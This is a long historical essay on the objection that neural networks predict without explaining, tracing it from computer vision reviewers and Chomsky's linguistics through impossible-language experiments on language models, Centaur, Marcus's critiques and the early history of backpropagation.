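Around 2005, a typical object recognition system had two stages. Researchers designed the first, which turned pixels into features. The second was a standard classifier, often an SVM, that learned to recognise objects from those features. Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs designed a well-known set of features for detecting pedestrians. These features record the directions in which brightness changes.

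Suppose the brightness around one pixel rises by 30 from left to right and by 40 from top to bottom. The change has a strength of √(30² + 40²) = 50 and a direction of about 53 degrees. The system sorts directions into nine bins of 20 degrees each, so this pixel adds 50 to the bin for 40 to 60 degrees. The system totals each bin within each small square of the picture, then divides the totals by the overall strength of the changes nearby. A window the size of a pedestrian produces 3,780 of these numbers, which go to the SVM.

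Each step has a reason. Making the whole picture brighter by a fixed amount leaves the differences unchanged. Doubling the contrast doubles every vote, and the division cancels this out. Adding up votes within a square lets an edge move a little without changing the features much. Dalal and Triggs varied these choices one at a time and reported which mattered. A reader could learn some facts about images and use the features in another system.

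A network with learned features offered such a reader much less. It might score better, but few people could say what its features were, and according to the French researcher, hardly anyone could have trained it. A reviewer who thought that a vision paper should teach its readers something about vision could easily see the network as a result that taught them nothing, which is the task version of the objection.

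LeCun thought that designers had left the most interesting problem, how to represent the input, to people when a machine could learn to solve it. In a talk, LeCun (2009) said that machine learning assumed an "intelligently designed" representation of the input, and that SVMs needed both a good representation and a good kernel. He called learning the features "the next frontier". But in *Deep Learning*, LeCun (2008) had conceded that only the hand-designed approach worked with 30 training examples per class, about the number in some of the best-known vision datasets of the time.

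### The scene-labelling paper

The clearest case of the objection at the point of decision is a paper from LeCun's own laboratory. Farabet, Couprie and colleagues (2012), in *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers*, described a system that labels every pixel of a photograph as road, building, sky and so on. The difficulty is that a small grey patch could belong to any of several things, so the system has to consider its surroundings. It works in four steps:

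1. It shrinks the picture to several sizes and runs the same convolutional network over each of them. A convolutional network applies the same learned detectors at every position. Each pixel thus gets a list of features that describe both its immediate surroundings and the wider scene.
2. Separately, it groups similar neighbouring pixels into segments and merges these into larger and larger segments, until one covers the whole picture.
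3. A small network predicts the mixture of categories in each segment.
4. Each pixel takes its label from the purest segment that contains it.

The measure of purity is entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the predicted share of each category. It is 0 for a segment with only one category and rises as the mixture becomes more even. For one grey pixel, the predictions might be these:

| Segment | Road | Building | Cloud | Entropy |
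| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small grey patch | 40% | 35% | 25% | 1.08 |
| Long grey strip | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.39 |
| Whole picture | 30% | 30% | 40% | 1.09 |

The strip has the lowest entropy, so the system labels the pixel "road".

Farabet and colleagues reported record accuracy on three standard datasets, with 8, 33 and 170 categories. Their system labelled a 320-by-240-pixel picture in less than a second on an ordinary processor, about ten times faster than its competitors.

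LeCun and his colleagues submitted their segmentation paper to CVPR, the leading conference on computer vision, and the reviewers gave it low scores. LeCun withdrew it and wrote a letter to the conference's chairs, which soon became public. He said he had expected good reviews because the paper had two new ideas about segmentation, beat all the published results on three datasets, was much faster than other methods, and used no hand-designed features. He was astonished that the reviewers had counted the lack of hand-designed features against it. He announced that he would stop submitting to vision conferences until more people there took an interest in learned features.

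LeCun's letter is good evidence that the use of learned features hurt the paper, but weaker evidence of why. He was angry, he was describing reviews of his own work, and he did not set out the reviewers' reasoning. They may have thought that people learn nothing about vision from a system that learns its own features. They may also have distrusted a method that had often disappointed people, or disliked something else about the paper. LeCun knew the conference well, having been one of its programme chairs in 2006, and he acknowledged in the letter that area chairs had rescued several of his earlier papers from bad reviews.

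If the reviewers did think there was nothing to learn from the paper, they were unfair. Farabet and colleagues had made the network use the same weights at every size of the picture, reasoning that objects look much the same near and far. Performance fell when they removed this constraint, which is a small finding about images, much like Dalal and Triggs's. The system was also not entirely learned, because people had designed the method for building the segments.

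The episode delayed the paper only slightly. *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers* appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in June 2012, the same month that CVPR met, but the episode deprived it of an audience of vision researchers. It may also have discouraged others, since Karpathy (2014), in *Feature Learning Escapades*, cited the letter as a famous example of the trouble that deep-learning papers had at vision conferences. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, wanted to work on learned features and did so even though he knew that many people in the field were sceptical.

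### The contests of 2011 and 2012

Networks were already winning vision contests. In 2011 a team from Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland won a competition to recognise German traffic signs with convolutional networks that got 0.54% of the signs wrong, compared with an average of 1.16% for people. The next best program, also a convolutional network, was co-written by LeCun and got 1.69% wrong. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, Schmidhuber used this result to dispute a 2015 claim by LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" such networks until 2012. He had a stake in who got the credit, but the contest was public. A sceptic could still reply that traffic signs are an easy case, because their makers design them to be recognisable and each picture shows one sign in the middle.

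The 2012 ImageNet result was much harder to dismiss. ImageNet's annual contest gave entrants 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and a program counted as right if the correct label was among its five best guesses. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a convolutional network trained on two graphics processors. It was wrong about 15% of the time, compared with about 26% for the next best entry.

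The vision researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed described how the result was received at a conference that October. He thought it had wrecked ten years of careful tuning. He said the people in the room, though not formal logicians, believed that a researcher should understand the features and be able to explain why each one was there. Then a student arrived with "a big black box" of 100 million parameters and beat everyone. When someone asked whether the model would still work if the image moved, the student did not understand the question, and LeCun answered it from the back of the room. Fei-Fei Li, whose group had built ImageNet, asked LeCun whether these models were fundamentally different from his models of the 1980s, and he was delighted to say that they were exactly the same.

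The researcher clearly embellished the story. He put the error rates at 17% and 27%, gave nearly twice the actual number of weights, and said Krizhevsky was about 17 years old. He was also on the winning side, but he described the losing side's values with some sympathy, and his description fits the way they wrote their papers.

### How quickly practice changed

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton credit the 2012 result with the "rapid adoption" of deep learning in computer vision. They are hardly neutral, but Karpathy, a more junior researcher, saw the same shift. During his first internship at Google, in 2011, researchers were thinking about how a network might learn features from unlabelled images and video. When he returned in 2013, they were training very large networks on labelled data and getting excellent results on one dataset after another. He had not expected such a leap and thought most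 of the field had not either.

Karpathy was even more surprised by what people could do with a network after this training. They removed its last layer, used the layers below as a fixed feature extractor, and put a simple classifier on top. This beat the best existing methods on many datasets that had little to do with ImageNet. So the old two-stage design survived for a while, with learned features in place of designed ones. Karpathy said he could easily imagine features learned from ImageNet being no use for pictures of birds or sculptures. Their usefulness was a discovery about images, and it came from a system that had learned its own features. The trained network also gave other researchers something they could use in their own work, which papers about networks had rarely done before.

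The success did not satisfy everyone who worked on networks. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced a way to show which parts of an image excite a given feature. It described the lack of insight into how these models achieve their performance as "deeply unsatisfactory" from a scientific standpoint, and warned that without that insight, progress comes down to trial and error.

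A page titled *Deep Learning*, from a computer vision group at McGill University, makes the complaint more bitterly. It describes a routine in which researchers adjust a network, press a button, record the score and write a paper, with "hacks that few care to analyze or really understand". When Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy in a 2017 talk at NIPS, LeCun called the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he agreed that understanding is good but argued that working inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them.

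By then the critics no longer controlled what vision conferences accepted. The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* includes the complaint that it had become hard to publish anything not about neural networks, and that students often no longer learned the older techniques.

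## Objections from linguistics and symbolic AI, 2011–2026

Most engineers working on language had accepted methods that learn from data well before those working on vision did. The computational linguist Steven Abney wrote in 1996 that within ten years statistical methods had gone from "virtually unknown" to "a fundamental given". Most of these methods were not neural networks, but they attracted the same complaint. At a symposium for MIT's 150th birthday in 2011, Steven Pinker asked the linguist Noam Chomsky about them. Chomsky, whose theories of grammar had shaped linguistics since the 1950s, said there had been some successes and a lot of failures. He added that the field had adopted a notion of success new to science, which "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data".

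In a 2012 interview with *The Atlantic*, Chomsky imagined closing the physics department and instead feeding a computer endless videos of the view from the window. He argued that the computer might predict what happens outside better than any physicist, but nobody would understand motion any more than before.

### Norvig on what science does

In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Peter Norvig denied that it was new to treat accurate modelling as scientific success. Norvig, then director of research at Google, had spent about 14 years trying to make language programs work with logical rules before he switched to probabilities. He looked through current issues of *Science* and *Cell* and the 2010 science Nobel prizes, and judged that every item was more about modelling the world accurately than about providing insight, though he admitted that he might be biased.

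One of Norvig's examples was the spelling rule "I before E except after C". In a trillion words of English text, "ie" is almost four times as common as "ei", so "I before E" is right about 79% of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers this to 75%, because of words like "science" and "ancient". Only counting reveals that the rule is wrong, but the counts don't explain English spelling. Norvig thought explaining it would take a model that includes sounds, syllables and the languages that words came from.

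Another of Norvig's examples helps his case less. If n judges all shake hands with one another, the number of handshakes is n(n − 1)/2. A table of the answers for 0 to 9 judges is equally accurate for a court of nine. Norvig called the formula and the table the same theory, but he conceded that the formula is more useful if Congress adds a judge. The formula covers cases that nobody has observed, which is much of what Chomsky wanted from an explanation.

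Norvig's argument was stronger against Chomsky's claims about what statistical models can do. In 1957 Chomsky had used "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" to argue that statistics cannot distinguish a grammatical nonsense sentence from the same words in reverse. Norvig trained a crude statistical model on books published before 1955, and it assigned the grammatical version a probability about 10,000 times higher. This result refutes Chomsky's claim but does not explain what makes the sentence grammatical.

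### The argument from impossible languages

Chomsky's better argument concerns hypothetical languages with rules that no known language uses. To turn "The dog in the corner will bark" into a question, an English speaker moves "will" to the front. A simpler rule would move the third word, which works for "The dog will bark" but here produces "In the dog the corner will bark?" The real rule depends on how the words group into phrases. Linguists have found such rules everywhere, but no language whose grammar works by counting words.

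Chomsky argues that human languages lack counting rules because children are born with a universal grammar that makes some languages learnable and others not. A learner that picked up counting rules as easily as the rules of real languages would not explain why human languages lack them, or why English has the form it does, even if it spoke perfect English. This is the cognitive version of the explanatory-insight objection, and researchers can test one of its premises.

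In *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (2023), Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull stated as fact that programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". They cited one experiment for this, from 2020, in which Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers trained older, recurrent networks on partly reversed sentences and other unnatural text. The networks still learned to match verbs to their subjects. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull also warned that a program like ChatGPT might misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone, a mistake that current models do not make.

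The evidence about human learners is less settled than it may seem. In 2003 Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught people some real rules of Italian and some invented rules based on word position. The learners mastered the invented rules about as well and as quickly as the real ones. The experimenters were mainly interested in a difference they found in a brain area associated with syntax (Chemla and Nefdt, *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, 2024). People can evidently learn an impossible rule as a kind of puzzle. The patterns in the world's languages also need not all come from how children learn, since the demands of communication and accidents of history shape languages too.

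### Kallini's experiments

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested the claim of equal facility on GPT-2 small, a language model with over 100 million weights. They rearranged a collection of English text in various ways, trained new networks on each version, and repeated each training five times. The table shows how the main rules would change one sentence. (The real rules mostly apply to tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads.)

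| Language | Rule | "She reads long old books slowly" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | slowly long She books reads old |
| Fixed shuffle | One arbitrary order for each sentence length | old She slowly reads books long |
| Local shuffle | A fixed reordering within each group of three | long She reads slowly old books |
| Even-odd | Every other word, then the rest | She long books reads old slowly |
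| Full reversal | The whole sentence backwards | slowly books old long reads She |
| Word hop | The verb's ending moves four words to the right | She read long old books slowly -s |

They measured learning by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts new text better. If a model gives the four words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256. The fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

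English, or a control version very close to it, had the lowest perplexity in every group of languages. The random shuffle was hardest, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the local ones. The gaps were much smaller for the reversed languages and minimal for the hop languages. In a closer test, the networks gave the moved verb ending a lower probability than an ending right after the verb, though they did learn where it belonged.

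We can infer little about the learner from the random-shuffle result. If five different words fit together in only one order, shuffling them at random creates 120 possible orders and multiplies the perplexity by the fifth root of 120, or about 2.6, for any learner. Bowers and Mitchell (2025) object in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* that the randomly shuffled language has no structure to learn.

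Reversal is different, because it loses no information. Suppose a language has only two sentences, "dogs bark" and "cats purr", and they are equally common. Whether a perfect predictor reads forwards or backwards, it gives the first word it reads a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1, so the sentence's probability is the same. This holds for any rearrangement that someone could undo, including the fixed shuffle. A perfect predictor would predict all these languages as well as English, so any gap comes from how the network learns or from a lack of data. Bowers and Mitchell reply that the fixed shuffle amounts to many arbitrary languages at once, one for each sentence length. This could explain slow learning without any human-like bias.

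Kallini and colleagues also examined the activity inside the networks trained on the hop languages. They gave a network two versions of a sentence, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, then copied the activity at one position and layer from the plural run into the singular run. If the network switched to predicting the plural ending, that activity must have carried the subject's number. The information stayed at the subject's position until about the third layer, then moved to the last word before the ending. It took the same route whether the ending came right after the verb or four places later. The researchers had therefore identified part of the networks' method, which they also used for the impossible rule.

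### What the comparison leaves out

Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, pointed out a flaw in the counting test. The ending sits next to the verb in the control language but four words away in the hop language, so the networks might have found the hop language harder only because of the distance. Linguists claimed that distant words relate to one another through phrases rather than counting, not that people prefer neighbouring words to distant ones.

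Hunter proposed a fairer comparison in which both languages move the ending. In "He clean the bookshelf with glee", a counting rule puts the ending after "glee", the fourth word after the verb, while a phrase-based rule puts it after "bookshelf", at the end of the verb's object. If networks learned the phrase-based rule more easily, they would show the preference that linguists attribute to people. Hunter admits that the phrase-based language is hard to build because every sentence needs an agreed analysis.

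In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) raised the more basic objection that linguists have no solid theory of what is impossible in language, which they argued makes Kallini's ranking of languages from less to more impossible arbitrary. Kallini and colleagues had acknowledged that they had no definition and were relying on clear examples. The lack of a theory also weakens Chomsky's side, because anyone who argues that people cannot learn some languages needs an account of which ones.

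### More languages

Two groups extended the tests beyond English and got different results. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on translations of the same sentences in twelve languages. In eleven of them, the real language had a lower average perplexity than all its rearranged versions throughout training. The exception was Italian, where swapping every pair of tokens made no significant difference. Perplexity separated real from rearranged languages less well when different languages were compared. Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English with its tokens shuffled in groups of three.

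Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, compared nine languages with six altered versions of each. GPT-2 learned the real language more easily in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about as many as expected by chance, but the results varied widely by type of alteration. The real language was easier to learn in eight of nine cases when the alteration swapped neighbouring tokens, but in only two of nine for full reversal and two of nine for swapping the first and third tokens. The paper's test of a counting rule also had the flaw that Hunter had described.

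Ziv and colleagues admitted that the disagreement might come from their changes to how the text was divided into tokens and to some details of training. They argued, reasonably, that ease of learning in a network should not depend on such details if it explains which languages exist. The same requirement applies to a smaller experiment, *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), which found reversed text far harder to learn than normal text, with a final error of 1.81 against 0.83. Each condition had only one training run, and no other group found nearly so large a gap for reversal.

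### A preference for nearby words

If the networks have a bias, it may be a preference for languages in which nearby words predict one another. McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, isolated this preference by building artificial languages from several sequences with simple internal patterns. In the control language the sequences came one after another, as in "abc def". In the test language they alternated, as in "adbecf", so a symbol's neighbours did not help predict it. With up to nine sequences interleaved, the useful symbol could be nine places back.

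GPT-2 eventually learned all these languages almost perfectly, coming within 1% of the lowest possible error. But it took longer to learn the interleaved ones, and generally longer the more sequences were interleaved. A network that fills in missing words, instead of always predicting the next one, showed no such delay. The bias may therefore come from having to predict words in order, which people also do when they listen.

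This finding about what makes some languages easier to learn could help explain why related words tend to be close together in human languages. But it does not explain why human languages lack counting rules, because a rule that always depends on the word two places back is about as local as many ordinary rules of grammar.

### Larger models

Most of these experiments used a network that was tiny by 2026 standards. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated them with models of up to 14 billion weights. The figures show how much higher the perplexity was than for the matching control language.

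| Altered language | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 34% | 39% | 39% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58% | 37% | 22% | 23% | 17% |
| Partial reversal | 10% | 7% | 6% | 5% | 3% |
| Word hop | 33% | 13% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

The largest model learns the reversal and counting languages almost as easily as ordinary language, which comes close to what Chomsky described. Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely less on grammar and more on meaning. The fixed-shuffle result fits this conclusion less well, since its gap hardly changed between half a billion and 7 billion weights.

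A more serious difficulty with using these results to support Chomsky is that the larger models had already read trillions of tokens of ordinary text before they saw the altered languages. They may have learned to decode rearranged English, much as a person who knows English can learn to read it backwards. Chomsky's argument is about a child's first language, so testing it would require training large networks from the start on impossible text, which would cost far more.

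So the claim of equal facility is false as a general claim about small networks, but close to true for some of the languages that interest linguists most. Bowers and Mitchell think the second fact is decisive. They argue that every learner must do badly on something, so failures prove little, while success with even some impossible languages falsifies the model. But a theorem that learners must fail somewhere does not predict where, so if networks tended to fail on the same languages as people, that would still need explaining.

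Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, treat the pattern of successes and failures as the object of study. Researchers can also try to give a network the missing bias. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with special training before the network saw any natural language, and reported a partial shift towards human-like preferences. Even full success would not show where children get the bias.

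### Are language models theories of language?

Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, took the boldest position in his 2023 paper *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, arguing that the models are themselves theories of language. They make precise predictions about real sentences, handle grammar and meaning together, and learn without a built-in universal grammar. No theory in Chomsky's generative tradition could produce a page of fluent text.

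The linguist Roni Katzir replied that large language models are poor theories of human linguistic ability. One of his objections, developed with Danny Fox, is that they do not separate what a speaker knows from how well the speaker performs. Most people get lost in "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died". With a pencil and some time, they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat and the rat died. A theory with a grammar and a limited memory explains both the confusion and why the pencil helps. A network that merely has difficulty with the sentence matches the confusion but does not explain why the pencil helps.

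Fox and Katzir also distinguish whether a sentence is grammatical from how likely it is. A long grammatical sentence is usually less probable than a short ungrammatical one, because every extra word lowers the probability. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing sentences that differ in a single word, but they then supply part of the theory themselves by deciding how to turn probabilities into judgements about grammar.

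Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald took a middle position in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025), arguing that language models do not replace linguistic theory but are useful evidence for it. The article drew about 25 commentaries, and some commentators doubted that this was a middle position. Jonathan Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz joked that Norm, the article's fictional linguist, was "on the menu" at the dinner to which he had been invited.

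In their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald said that linguistics contains the best account of human linguistic competence. They want to use language models as model systems, which is roughly the use McCloskey suggested for networks in 1991. Philip Resnik had asked why anyone would expect aliens who learned English from text to process it as people do. Futrell and Mahowald answered that sharks and dolphins find prey by different senses, but a scientist who knew only dolphins would still learn a lot from a shark, including which parts of the dolphin's method are not necessary for finding prey.

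This seems the most defensible position, and it gives the models a real but limited role in explanation. A network that learns English without a built-in grammar is strong evidence that English can be learned that way from enough data, which weakens one argument for universal grammar. It is much weaker evidence about children, who hear far less language, and it doesn't show which grammar the network has learned. Futrell and Mahowald also say that the models' success favours the tradition that explains language by patterns of use, because the models came from that tradition. They allow that networks might contain the structures of generative grammar, in which case both traditions would have been partly right.

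### Centaur

The same dispute reached psychology in July 2025, when Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published Centaur in *Nature*. They collected the results of 160 psychological experiments, which included tasks on gambling, memory and category learning. More than 60,000 participants had made over 10 million choices in these experiments. The researchers wrote each session out as text, then trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion weights, to predict the participants' choices.

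Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than the psychologists' specialised models did in almost every experiment. Its average error, measured as −ln p for each choice, was 0.44, against 0.56 for the specialised models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. Centaur thus typically gave about 64% probability to the choice a person made, while the specialised models gave about 57%. It also kept its advantage when the experimenters changed a task's story or structure.

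Bowers and colleagues called Centaur a model without a theory. They showed that it could repeat 256 digits from memory, while most people manage about seven. This is a good objection to calling Centaur a simulation of the human mind, but adding a memory limit would remove this mismatch without explaining anything.

Wei Liu and Nai Ding raised a more damaging problem. When they removed or replaced the instructions for some tasks, Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions. It may have been relying on patterns in the earlier choices. If a participant repeats the last choice 80% of the time, a program can predict well by always predicting a repeat, without any information about the task. Such a prediction does little to explain why the person chose as they did.

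Binz and colleagues had anticipated part of the complaint. In one case they used Centaur to improve a theory that people could read. Participants chose between two products using experts' ratings. Under a simple model, people pick the product with more good ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the simple model did not, and found that in these people had followed the reliable expert even against the majority. They replaced the tie-break with a weighted average of the two strategies, and the new model predicted about as well as Centaur.

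Here psychologists used an opaque network, Centaur, to learn how much predictable behaviour their theory was missing and where to look for it. The explanation is in the simple model, which Centaur helped them find. But this was one of 160 experiments, and a fairly easy one, because the choices depended on a handful of ratings.

### Marcus's ten limits

Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had studied the past tense with Pinker, raised the broadest objections from symbolic AI. His *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) listed ten limits of deep learning, and a survey, *Recent Advances in Deep Learning* (2018), repeated seven of them. Most of the ten were about capability, and the models of 2026 have overcome many of them.

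| Limit | Kind of claim | In 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needs too much data | Capability | True of initial training, not of new tasks |
| Transfers poorly to new situations | Capability | Mostly out of date |
| Has no natural way to handle hierarchy | Capability | Wrong |
| Struggles with open-ended inference | Capability | Wrong |
| Is not transparent enough | Explanatory | Still largely true |
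| Makes poor use of prior knowledge | Capability | Mostly out of date |
| Cannot inherently tell causes from correlations | Capability | Out of date as a practical limit |
| Assumes a mostly stable world | Capability | Partly true |
| Gives answers that nobody can fully trust | Capability | Still true, though errors are rarer |
| Is hard to engineer with | Both | Partly true |

The claim about data is stronger for initial training than for learning new tasks afterwards. Qwen2.5 was trained on about 18 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times the roughly 100 million words that researchers use to imitate a child's experience of language. But once trained, a model can often pick up a new task from a few examples or a written instruction, which is also how people now give it prior knowledge. Transfer has also improved. The 3-billion-weight Llama model went from ordinary English to fully reversed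 English and did no worse than its control.

On hierarchy, Futrell and Mahowald describe two studies of the rule for forming questions. In the 2018 study, networks learned a shortcut based on word order. In the 2025 study, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained networks on the same data with a different objective, and those networks learned the rule based on phrases. On open-ended inference, current models produce new mathematical proofs and write and debug long programs, which requires many steps nobody has laid out for them.

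Marcus was right that correlations in a fixed set of data do not reveal causes, but this is true for any learner. Models are no longer confined to fixed data, because they now work as agents that can change a program, run it and observe the result. They can also look up recent events, but they may still fail when conditions differ from those in training, and they still make confident mistakes.

The complaint about transparency, which is the opacity version of the objection, has held up best, since none of the gains in capability answered it. The complaint about engineering is partly the missing-theory version, since Marcus wanted guarantees like those engineers have for bridges. Companies have built very large businesses on these models without such guarantees, relying mostly on testing instead.

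Marcus recommended that researchers keep using deep learning but also pursue learning without labels, combine networks with symbols, and draw more on psychology. Developers have since done some of this, though not necessarily because of him. Language models learn by predicting unlabelled text, and many now use calculators and ordinary programs. They still rely mainly on the networks, whereas he wanted symbols to have a larger role.

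### Whether the objections slowed anything

There is little sign that these objections affected the people building the models. Google paid a reported £400 million for the deep-learning company DeepMind in 2014, three years after Chomsky's remark. OpenAI released its first GPT model five months after Marcus's paper. Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023, and GPT-4 came out six days after Chomsky and colleagues complained that "so much money and attention" was going to "so little a thing". By 2024 critics were pointing to Google's order for six or seven small nuclear reactors to power its data centres.

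Investors were paying for what the models could do, so an argument that the models explained nothing gave them no reason to stop. The models' builders mostly ignored linguistics. Quanta Magazine's *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?* (2025) describes them as having "set aside decades of research in linguistics", a gamble that seemed to succeed.

Linguists, by contrast, study models mainly for scientific reasons. Futrell and Mahowald describe an estrangement between linguists and the people who build language models. They blame it partly on AI researchers who think that language is too complex for any theory a person could understand, and they worry that linguists will disengage in turn. Cost is not a good reason to stay away, since they estimate that training one of the small models linguists use takes about 36 cents' worth of electricity. If Chomsky's objection delayed any research,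 it was probably linguists' work on these models. Yet Kallini and colleagues designed their experiments to test his claim, and most of the later studies of impossible languages responded to theirs.

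## How much delay the objection caused

Chomsky and Marcus do not seem to have delayed the builders of language models, but earlier critics may have delayed earlier researchers. Estimating that delay requires imagining a history in which critics still doubted what neural networks could do, but nobody argued that they explained nothing. The objection can have delayed researchers only when nothing else was stopping them. If a group in 1970 lacked both encouragement and a fast enough computer, encouragement would not have sped up its work until the computer arrived.

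Four other causes could also explain the delay. Researchers had no good method for training hidden units, their computers were slow, they had little data, and funders withheld money for reasons unrelated to the objection. A network needs little more than a training method to learn exclusive-or, but the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 also needed 1.2 million labelled photographs and hardware that nobody had in the 1980s.

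### The discoveries of backpropagation

Backpropagation existed in some form long before most connectionists had it. Yuxi Liu's *backstory of backpropagation* begins with control theory, the mathematics of steering machines such as rockets. By the 1950s, control theorists could calculate how every steering decision affected the final result by working backwards from the end in a single sweep.

A cart on a smooth track illustrates how backpropagation saves work. Each second, the cart's position grows by its speed, and its speed grows by the size of the driver's push. Over a four-second trip, one unit of push in each successive second moves the cart 3, 2, 1 and 0 units further along, because later pushes have less time to act. An engineer could find these numbers by rerunning the trip once for each push, but starting at the last second and adding 1 for each step back is quicker. Backpropagation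 works backward in much the same way, with layers in place of seconds and weights in place of pushes. For a network with 18,629 weights, the rerunning method takes 18,630 runs for every adjustment, while backpropagation takes about as much work as three runs.

| Date | Who | Aim | What came of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1950s and 1960s | Control theorists | Steering machines at the lowest cost | Engineers used it, but not on neural networks |
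| 1967 | Shun-ichi Amari | Training networks with several layers | Hardly anyone else working on networks took it up |
| 1970 | Seppo Linnainmaa | Tracking how rounding errors build up | Almost nobody cited his thesis, in Finnish, before the 2010s |
| 1971–1974 | Paul Werbos | A mathematical model of intelligence | He got his doctorate by using it for political forecasting |
| 1982 | David Rumelhart | Training hidden units | He, Hinton and Williams made it famous in 1986 |

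The control theorists and Linnainmaa were working on other problems, so discouragement cannot explain why they did not train networks. Amari, however, did have networks in mind. *Historical Context and Timeline* credits him with proposing gradient descent for multilayer networks in 1967, and he published the idea in English in an American engineering journal. Rumelhart later accepted that Amari had found the method but said that he "didn't do anything with it".

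It is harder to explain why Widrow, who trained single units by gradient descent in 1960, then spent years trying to train two layers without it. The obstacle was that his units gave all-or-nothing outputs. Suppose a small change in a weight raises a hidden unit's weighted sum from −0.80 to −0.79. A threshold unit stays off, so the network's error stays the same and gives no information about whether the change helped. A smooth unit's output rises from 0.310 to 0.312, and the effect on the error shows whether the change helped.

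Widrow recalled that nobody knew about this at the time, although Rosenblatt's 1962 book has a section on units with continuous outputs. Liu admits to being puzzled, but guesses that the main cause was bad luck, followed by the belief that real nerve cells send only all-or-nothing signals. Other guesses are that researchers wanted to build logical functions and that they distrusted gradient descent. The complaint that networks explain nothing is not among these guesses. If the belief about nerve cells did hold researchers back, they missed the method partly because they wanted their networks to work like the brain.

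### Paul Werbos and his advisers

Werbos's case is the best evidence that discouragement kept backpropagation out of use. As a doctoral student at Harvard in about 1971, he tried to turn Freud's idea of a flow of psychic energy into mathematics and arrived at a way to train multilayer networks. He then tried for about ten years to interest people in it, without success.

Werbos recalled several different objections to his method. Larry Ho, an expert in control theory, told him he would have to prove some theorems first. Stephen Grossberg said the work was either wrong or already done, but he was not sure which. After Werbos simplified the method until it looked obvious, his committee told him it would work but was too trivial for a Harvard doctorate. Meanwhile, he had lost his funding and was living on soybean soup.

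Werbos also took the idea to Minsky. He told Olazaran that Minsky had said the work was not promising and that every modeller used all-or-nothing neurons. In a 1993 interview, Werbos added that Minsky was afraid nobody would believe two non-biologists who contradicted the biologists. Werbos thought that Minsky had also been put off such methods by his own learning machine, the "jitters machine". It estimated the effect of one adjustable setting at a time, like the rerunning method in the cart example, which is far too slow for a large network.

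Minsky remembered the visit too. He told Olazaran that the idea was trivial, needed about 100,000 repetitions, could not learn anything difficult and would probably get stuck in a local minimum. He added that there was still no theory of which problems it suited. This last remark is the missing-theory version of the objection, but it followed a list of doubts about capability, and Minsky was speaking almost twenty years later. Ho made a similar objection when he demanded theorems. The other reasons Werbos heard concerned biology, reputation or novelty.

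Werbos finally got help from the political scientist Karl Deutsch, who had a theory of nationalism that ten graduate students had failed to fit to data. Werbos fitted it using backpropagation. He received his doctorate in 1974 for a thesis whose title mentioned regression and the behavioural sciences but not neural networks. Laveen Kanal, a specialist in pattern recognition, borrowed a copy in 1975 and let it get buried under other papers. He later wondered whether a better title or a tidier desk would have helped, or whether he was by then "so tuned away from artificial neural networks" that nothing would have.

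In 1981 Werbos proposed to Charles Smith, the director of his centre at MIT, that the method be applied to networks. Werbos says Smith thought the idea could work but considered him the wrong person for it because he was a civil servant. Smith then moved to a foundation that helped fund Rumelhart and McClelland's research group. Werbos believes his idea reached them by word of mouth, but Rumelhart firmly denied this.

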